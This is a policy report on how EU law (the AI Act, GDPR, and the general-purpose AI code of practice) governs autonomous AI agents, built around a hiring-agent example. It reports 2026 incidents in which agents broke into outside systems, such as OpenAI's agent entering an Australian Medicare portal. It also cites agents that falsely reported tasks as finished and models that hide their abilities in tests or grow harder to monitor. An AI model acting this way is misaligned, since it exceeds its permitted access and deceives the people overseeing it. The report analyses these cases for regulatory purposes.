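The agent that filled the manager's calendar worked through several steps in one afternoon, and the manager saw only the result of the last.

| Step | Effect on candidates | What the manager could still change that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | Rules out anyone who does not meet them | Everything, by starting a new search |
| Finds 400 profiles and opens 60 | Leaves 340 people unread | The selection, if the agent saved the results |
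| Writes to 20 people | Tells them about the job | Can send a correction but cannot unsend a message |
| Answers questions about pay and shifts | A wrong answer may lead someone to withdraw | Can write again, perhaps too late |
| Drops 15 people | Ends their chance of an interview | Can reopen the conversations, if aware of them |
| Books 5 interviews | Gives these people a chance at the job | Can cancel |

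Dropping the 15 is the agent's clearest decision under Article 22. They had discussed the job, and software alone ended their chance of getting it. The manager will choose only among people the agent selected, though the employer could say that the manager makes the real decision after the interviews. The court's reasoning about credit scores suggests that a shortlist can be a decision too if the manager relies on it this heavily.

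The argument is weaker for people the agent never wrote to. Unlike the woman in the SCHUFA case, who had asked for a loan, these people had not sought the job, so they would find it as hard to show a significant effect here as they would under Article 86 of the AI Act.

If Article 22 covers the 15 people, the employer needs one of the article's exceptions. None of the 15 gave explicit consent, and an employer dealing with only 20 people can hardly claim that automatic rejection was necessary. The safe course is for the manager to read the 15 conversations and decide whether to end them. This is a modest burden, and it applies today whether or not the agent counts as high-risk.

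### Choosing when to involve a person

An employer might go further and require approval for everything. The manager would then have to approve the criteria, each of the 60 profiles before the agent opened it, the 20 first messages, the 15 rejections and the 5 bookings. That makes 101 approvals, not counting replies to candidates. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 50 minutes, and the manager would probably stop reading long before the end. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. Oversight works only if the software that decides when to ask a person does so at the right moments.

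*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can do part of the oversight before the agent acts. It finds this approach compatible with the abilities listed in Article 14(4). In the hiring example, the manager could approve the criteria, the list of 20 before the agent writes to anyone, and the list of 15 before it drops them. The manager could also supply approved answers about pay and shifts. These few checks would cover the steps that are hardest to undo.

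The paper leaves open who should be responsible for such planning. Article 14 binds providers, while Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign people to oversight. The paper argues that if intervening during use is not effective enough by itself, providers must design systems that also allow oversight in advance. The agent's seller would then have to build in the pauses, and the employer would have to assign someone to use them.

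A reviewer also needs reliable information at each pause. Nannini and colleagues cite research on deployed agents that reported finishing a task when the underlying system showed otherwise. The manager should therefore see the messages and search results as well as the agent's summary. But a log detailed enough for this is also a file on 60 people who may not know that the employer has looked at them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats this as a separate compliance problem, because the log contains the data it is supposed to protect.

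### Five challenges for the AI Act

Gardhouse and colleagues examine five challenges, including oversight. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

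This uneven performance is their first challenge. They consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's performance measures, but Article 15 treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safes as the remedies. If the hiring agent tried to fill the vacancy quickly by favouring people who answer within minutes, a backup would not help because there would be no technical fault.

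The second challenge is **misuse**. Criminals can run their own agents or hijack someone else's. The Act puts its most demanding duties on developers of the most advanced models, while deployers have few duties specific to misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues add that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and less well when the harm comes from a long series of actions that each look innocent.

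An agent may compromise **privacy** by carrying information from one setting into another. An assistant booking a medical appointment may need to give the clinic its user's medical history, but not their bank details. The data rules in Article 10 suit a dataset that the provider can prepare before sale, but an agent gathers much of its information as it works. Data-protection impact assessments have a similar weakness, because an employer may not know in advance what data the agent will process or why.

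Gardhouse and colleagues use **equity** to cover both unequal access to agents and unfair decisions by them. People with money and technical skill may gain most from agents, and the Act addresses this mainly through voluntary measures. It addresses unfair decisions largely through impact assessments and data rules, which have the gaps described in earlier sections.

The last challenge is **oversight**. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has specified what should trigger it, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions cannot be reversed. Close supervision is also expensive and removes much of the reason for buying an agent.

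Gardhouse and colleagues trace these difficulties to three assumptions in the Act: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a well-defined role. They draw three lessons for lawmakers:

- Rules should look beyond the model or system to the tools, permissions and surroundings that shape what an agent does.
- Responsibility is spread across many companies. A firm that supplies an agent's search tool may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, so its duties depend mostly on contracts. Pooling information in the EU's AI Office would be a start.
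- Regulators need a continuing view of agents in use, and the staff to interpret it. The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025 for all its work, while METR, a private organisation that focuses on the risks of advanced agents, had 30.

Most of the analysis concerns an agent that is both high-risk and built on one of the most advanced models, the case where the Act is strictest. Ordinary agents have fewer rules to satisfy, so their gaps are likely to be wider. The criticism about boundaries is less conclusive, because an employer can set them. An agent that can use only one networking site and one mailbox is much easier to assess than one with access to the whole company network.

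### The supervisor's problem

Regulators mostly act after something goes wrong, by finding out why and requiring the firm to prevent it from happening again. Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funded, studied this approach in UK platform regulation, data protection, UK financial services and the AI Act, and argue that it works poorly for agents. An agent may not respond the same way twice, so a regulator can learn little from one breach about the next, and the agent's explanation of what it did may not give the real cause. Firms also have a reason to avoid detailed monitoring, because it creates evidence against them.

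The organisation using the agent is still responsible for what it does. Reed and colleagues describe an automated system at the Dutch tax authority that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data-protection regulator rejected this argument and said that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. An employer that blamed its hiring agent could expect the same answer.

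It is harder to say when an agent has performed badly enough to break a rule. Reed and colleagues suggest, as an interim standard, that the agent should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Experienced recruiters could judge whether they would have dropped the same 15 people, but they would be less help with a search through thousands of profiles, which no recruiter would attempt by hand.

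Reed and colleagues also want supervisors to have access to logs and test results while a system is running, and possibly the power to suspend it. They accept this is practical only with automation. A 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority recommended that the regulator develop AI agents for this purpose, though those agents would also need oversight.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several agents reached computer systems outside the companies that were running them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI's included the Hugging Face case mentioned earlier and one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

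The best-documented case began when OpenAI gave an internal agent an ordinary request to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the case, drawing on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

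OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but its security team documented the breach only in August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. The delay shows a limit of Article 12, since logs do little to stop harm if nobody examines them in time.

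The direct harm appears to have been small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), acting prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data were aggregated statistics that included no individual's medical data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the agent had entered a government system without permission, and the government did not know about it for almost twelve weeks.

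A discrimination audit would not have looked for any of this. It compares how a system treats people in different groups, but this agent selected and rejected nobody, so there were no selection rates to compare. An auditor could have tested whether the agent's report on medical spending treated men and women fairly, and found nothing wrong.

Fairness measures can miss an agent's misconduct in hiring too. If an agent broke into a networking site's private records and then shortlisted men and women at equal rates, its impact ratio would still be 1.00, because the ratio is calculated from the people selected and doesn't reflect how the agent got its information.

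The Australian government treated the breach as a security problem. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers reporting duties, criminal offences, coordination between agencies and the government's cyber defences.

### Are the existing oversight duties enough?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act already covers agents because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them, though they are not a separate legal category. The bans on harmful manipulation apply to agents, and the transparency rules for systems that interact with people have applied to them since August 2026. The 20 people who received the hiring agent's messages should therefore be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. The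 Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and is seeking outside help to evaluate the safety of agents.

Commission officials have taken a firmer line since the summer's incidents, which have also led to inquiries. Soares quotes a spokesperson saying the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Legal experts told Soares it remains unclear how the Act's powers apply to models that companies are still testing.

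Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the oversight duties assume people can follow what an agent does and can halt or reverse it, which may not be technically feasible. In their view, Article 14 relies on human attention, but controlling an agent also requires technical tools, such as software that detects unusual behaviour. They want the European standards for high-risk systems to explain how a provider can meet the oversight duty for an autonomous agent, ideally before the duty takes effect in December 2027. A draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues believe Article 14 requires choosing the right form of oversight for each action as an agent runs, and they wrote in April 2026 that no tool could yet do this.

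The critics are right about standards, though the Act's wording is less of an obstacle than they suggest. Article 14 already requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context. A standard could turn this into specific requirements, such as which actions need approval first and what records the reviewer must see. It could also define what counts as a safe state when a system is stopped. If the manager stops the hiring agent after it has written to 12 of the 20 people, some of those 12 may be waiting for an answer about pay, and stopping is safe for them only if somebody takes over the conversations.

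Even a good standard would leave two gaps. First, overriding the agent would come too late for irreversible actions unless the agent had to get approval before taking them. Second, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III does not list researching medical spending as a high-risk use, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to oversee OpenAI's agent even if the portal had been in Europe.

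## How did the EU add general-purpose models to its AI law?

Chapter V of the AI Act applies to companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them, whereas the oversight duties in Article 14 depend on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no such chapter, and the EU's legislators did not agree on one until December 2023. In between, they produced three drafts that differed on who should be responsible for a system with no fixed use.

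### Three drafts and a compromise

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first attempt in November 2021, when Slovenia, then its chair, circulated a text on systems with generally applicable functions, such as translation, speech recognition and question answering. Selling such a system would not by itself have brought it under the Act. Anyone who used it for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would have become the provider. Developers of large models would have had no obligations under the Act, while their customers would have had to show that a model they hadn't built met the high-risk requirements.

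The governments reversed this in their common position of 6 December 2022. If a general-purpose system could be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them to such systems. A provider could avoid this by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. But it had to do so in good faith, could not rely on the exclusion if it had good reason to expect misuse, and had to act against any misuse it discovered. A seller that knew employers were using its agent to hire could not have avoided the requirements just by excluding that use in its terms of service. The exception in today's Article 25(2) has no such conditions.

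OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to influence the governments' text. The European Parliament, which had more time to react, voted 499 to 28 in June 2023 for a position that regulated "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, examine their training data for possible biases, and register each model in an EU database. These duties had no size threshold.

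In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They preferred codes of conduct, partly because they feared that regulation would hold back young European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Parliament insisted on binding duties. On 8 December, after three days of talks, negotiators settled on modest duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the few most capable.

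| Text | Who would answer for an agent used in hiring |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | The seller, if it intended the agent for hiring |
| Council draft, November 2021 | Whoever gave the agent a hiring use |
| Council, December 2022 | The seller, unless it had validly excluded all high-risk uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | The provider of the hiring system, with separate duties for the model's developer, including checks for bias |
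| Final Act | The seller or the employer, with separate duties for the model's developer under Chapter V |

### Which models count

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore set an indicative test, under which a model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech can meet this test but still falls outside the definition, because it does one narrow job.

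A common rule of thumb for language models shows what the numbers mean:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. Three hypothetical models each fall into a different class.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | Below the indicative test |
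| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose model |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose model, presumed to have systemic risk |

The Act itself sets the upper threshold. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman (*Art. 52 AI Act*), requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

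Training computation is a convenient threshold because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. But better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed number will miss some capable models. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists some of the criteria from Annex XIII, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

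Autonomy and tool use matter most for agents, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how long they can work unsupervised. The European Commission accepts that these factors can be decisive. None of the criteria directly measures how a model treats different demographic groups.

### What developers must do

Article 53 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act as originally adopted, sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

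- keep technical documentation that the authorities can request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave badly. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties.

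The seller of the hiring agent benefits most from the model developer's duty to inform companies that build on its model. If the developer withholds the information, the seller can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But the developer does not have to test how its model ranks job candidates.

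Parliament wanted to require developers to examine training data for bias, but the final law kept only a documentation requirement. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation must cover the methods used to detect identifiable biases "where applicable". Developers must therefore describe any checks they made, but Article 53 does not require them to make any.

### How Chapter V replaces the early assumptions

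The EU's AI law classifies general-purpose models by their capability rather than their task. A CV scorer is high-risk because of its intended use, while a model can be classified as having systemic risk before anyone has decided how to use it. The law can therefore classify a model whose seller names no use, but the classification doesn't indicate whether the model is suitable for hiring.

The chapter concerns society as a whole rather than a group of applicants. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Such harm can spread through the many products built on a model. A developer does not need a list of the people who would lose electricity to assess whether its model would help someone attack a power grid, and an impact ratio would add nothing to that assessment.

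The chapter also replaces a one-time test with continuing duties. The Commission told Soares that developers' obligations apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. A developer must therefore keep its risk assessment current as it updates the model. But the assessment concerns large-scale harm and may not cover an update that changes which job applicants get interviews.

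Chapter V could cover discrimination. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that models may pose, and the Commission's August 2026 announcement listed threats to fundamental rights. But a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and even a simple CV scorer can discriminate against women. The case for treating hiring bias as systemic would be strongest if one advanced model disadvantaged the same group at thousands of employers. The AI Office could then require the developer to reduce the risk, but Chapter V would not entitle rejected candidates to notice or an explanation.

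| | Rules for high-risk systems | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers them | A listed use or a role in product safety | Generality, with extra duties for high-impact capabilities |
| Main concern | Harm to people's health, safety or rights in a particular use | Transparency and, for the most capable models, large-scale harm |
| Who has the duties | Providers and deployers of systems | Developers of models |
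| When they assess | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Throughout the model's life |
| Treatment of bias | Data checks, with group performance reported where appropriate | Documentation of any checks, with mitigation if the risk is systemic |
| Who enforces them | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

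The July 2026 amendments blur the division of enforcement, because under the new Article 75 the AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If a model developer sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. The agent in the hiring example runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise its seller. In either case, the employer normally answers to a national authority.

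### The fairness rules wait

Under the original timetable, the duties for hiring systems and other uses in Annex III would have started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models. The amendments took effect six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

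The EU's legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much. These reasons are credible, since a provider can hardly prove that its agent is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy.

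The delay still affects most of the Act's protections against unfair decisions, including the data requirements, human oversight, logs, notices to candidates and fundamental rights impact assessments. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it can have little effect before December 2027. Until then, a rejected candidate has to rely mainly on data-protection and discrimination law.

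Equality bodies face a similar wait. The amended Article 77 lets them obtain documents that companies keep under the Act by going through the authority that supervises the AI system. But companies that sell AI hiring agents do not yet have to produce the technical documentation that would show how they checked for bias.

### Which standards exist

The Act relies on European standards to turn its broad requirements into specific tests. If a company follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

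In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, they had produced one standard, on providers' quality management systems, and the others were still in development. A quality management standard can help a seller organise its testing, but it doesn't settle how to compare an agent's treatment of men and women.

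No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and by October the Commission had not requested one. It directs developers to the code of practice instead. Under Chapter V, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, developers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code until a standard exists. A developer that follows neither must demonstrate another adequate way to comply. Signing the code protects a developer less than following a standard would, because the code gives no presumption of conformity.

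The July amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act, a formal type of EU decision. The legislators thought this approval was unnecessary because the code has limited legal effect. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

### The first enforcement test

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people.

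The AI Office began by sending providers of the most advanced models requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' intrusions, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

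By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it asked about discrimination.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

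According to Soares, OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required about the RubyGems incident in May. This possible breach looks simple to prove. Proving that a company assessed its risks badly would be harder, because the Commission would have to show what an adequate assessment would have found.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies two exclusions for research that may give the companies a more basic defence. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for such work before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation whose central concepts concern selling products and putting them into use.

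The law's text gives some support to the Commission's view that the duties begin with pre-training. Developers must notify the Commission once they learn that a model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk, which may be months before release. That rule would have little purpose if the law did not cover unreleased models.

The AI Act less clearly covers models that developers use only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts purely internal processes, unless the model poses systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". A company that runs an unreleased model only on its own premises in California could argue that it has not put a system into service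 under that definition.

Article 2(8) also keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. The definition of such testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so it poorly fits an agent that escapes by accident and breaks into another company's servers, even though the break-in happens in the real world.

The Commission's case would be strongest against a model already on sale in the EU when the incident happened, because the exclusions cover only work before release. Stan reports that the Hugging Face attack involved two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol. For an unreleased model, the companies have the better reading of the definition, although the Commission better explains why the notification rule exists. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

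Even a clear victory might not prevent another incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer ordered to restrict a model can reply that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He wants regulators to specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

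## What does the EU code of practice require of model developers?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns the broad duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act into specific steps, including safety practices. Independent experts wrote it in several drafts, with comments from hundreds of people in industry, universities and civil society. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety practices the AI Office is now questioning, have both signed it.

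The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to meet the Act's copyright duty. Any developer of a general-purpose model can use these two. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. It covers the developer of the hiring agent's model only if that model is among the most advanced, and it does not cover the agent's seller or the employer.

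### Who signed, and what signing achieves

Twenty-six companies initially signed the code, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, but it still has to obey the Act.

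Sources disagree about the code's legal effect. In *EU's AI Code of Practice*, written for the trade association techUK, Maiziere (2025) says that following the code "can provide a presumption of conformity". European Parliament Research attributes that effect only to harmonised standards, and the law supports this view. Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but grant the presumption only to those who follow harmonised standards. Article 56 does not mention a presumption. It requires the AI Office to encourage codes that spell out the duties in those two articles, and the Commission to assess whether the codes are adequate.

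The European Commission calls the code an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, but under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still has a considerable practical benefit, because the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the code. Signatories therefore know what the AI Office will check, although it can still find that they broke the Act.

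Developers also had a reason to help produce a workable code. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Act let the Commission impose common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or was inadequate.

### Identifying and testing risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides its safety chapter into ten commitments. A developer first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, then applies that framework to each model.

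It identifies the risks by two routes. One is a fixed list of four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes such attacks or accidents easier to cause
- **loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- **cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale
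- **harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

In the other route, the developer lists further possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. Possible sources include a model's autonomy, its access to tools and its discriminatory bias. This step suits agents better than a bias audit does, because a developer can do it before anyone has given the agent a task or drawn up a list of applicants.

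The developer must then evaluate the model using methods that bring out its full abilities. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, give it tools and surrounding software equivalent to what it is expected to have in use, and guard against the model hiding its abilities during a test. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most of these evaluations. Independent outside experts must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

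Testing with tools is another clear improvement for agents, because a model that answers questions harmlessly may behave differently once it has a browser and a mailbox. But the evaluations cover only the risks the developer has identified as systemic, so if discrimination isn't among them, nobody has to check whether the model contacts men and women at equal rates.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

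For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges every risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model if necessary, and repeat the assessment.

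This step in the code is only a partial improvement on the audit required by New York's bias law. It is stricter because the developer must act on the results, but the developer also chooses the limit. Two companies could set different tiers for the same risk and both follow the code, whereas two auditors with the same four counts would calculate the same impact ratio. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that leaving so much to providers could weaken the constraints on agents.

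By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must have given the AI Office a report explaining its decision. It must also establish who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work and providing assurance to the board. The code's suggested arrangement separates the executive who monitors risk from those who run research and products.

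### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the developer must keep gathering information about the model's abilities, tendencies and effects. The suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, conversations with affected groups and privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs. If the developer sells its own products built on the model, it must monitor the model in those products. The developer must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days.

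The developer must update its report if a change seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Such changes include further training, new tools and new uses. The developer must finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change to the model. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and tendencies have not changed. These rules suit agents far better than an annual audit, but the developer may not know that an employer has connected its model to a personnel database.

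If a model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

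The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a company that rarely checks its logs gets more time to report. OpenAI documented the Australian Medicare breach in August 2026. If the code had applied and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 5 September at the latest, five days before it told the Australian agency. The report would have gone to regulators, and the code sets no deadline for telling the victim.

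Incident reporting suits agents because it covers what they do, including break-ins, which bias audits don't measure. The 15-day rule could also cover discrimination. If the hiring agent illegally rejected women, the developer of its model might have to report this, even if the developer had never classed discrimination as a systemic risk. But someone would first have to discover the pattern and tell the developer.

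### How discrimination moved from the main list

Large-scale illegal discrimination was originally one of the main risks in the code.

| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that signatories must treat as systemic |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to an optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | An example that developers must consider, but need not treat as systemic |

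The code's first draft listed discrimination alongside cyber-attacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale manipulation, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) gave two examples: widespread use of models in important automated decisions, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products. A hiring agent sold to thousands of employers fits both examples.

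The third draft of the code made it optional for developers to assess most risks to fundamental rights. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act called the change dangerous and undemocratic in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology. They wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the final deal between Parliament and the governments.

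Civil society groups wrote in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, CDT (2025), that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a developer had selected. The developer could also refuse to give companies building on its model any information about a risk it had left out. The seller of the hiring agent might then learn nothing about how the model treats women. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the draft was moving away from the Act's spirit on transparency and fundamental rights.

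The final code partly restored non-discrimination by including it among the examples that developers must draw on when they list possible risks. A developer can still leave discrimination off its list if it decides that the risk is not systemic. But its report to the AI Office must describe how it identified the risks, so the AI Office can ask why discrimination is missing. The public may not be able to ask, because developers publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

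### Does discrimination belong with the high-risk rules?

The drafters thought other laws could deal better with risks to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports that they pointed to the Act's rules for AI systems, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. On this view, discrimination depends on how someone uses a model. The developer doesn't know the job, the applicants or the employer's criteria, and the high-risk rules apply to companies that know these things.

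The drafters also read the Act's definition of systemic risk narrowly, as covering only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT replied that Recital 110 refers to international approaches that already recognise harmful bias and discrimination as risks of these models. The definition supports the drafters' reading, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. But the definition doesn't justify excluding discrimination in every case, and the final code leaves that decision to an assessment of each model.

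The argument about use is weaker. One of the considerations the second draft listed for choosing risks was whether developers could meaningfully assess a risk themselves. By putting discrimination on the main list, the drafters implied that developers could assess it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared models to car engines, which someone should check before they go into many different cars.

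Some discrimination is also visible only across many uses. Suppose 1,000 employers use agents built on the same model, and each agent considers 100 men and 100 women. The model slightly favors men, so each employer interviews 30 men and 27 women on average.

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 30 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
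| All 1,000 employers | 30,000 of 100,000 | 27,000 of 100,000 | 0.90 | 14.9 |

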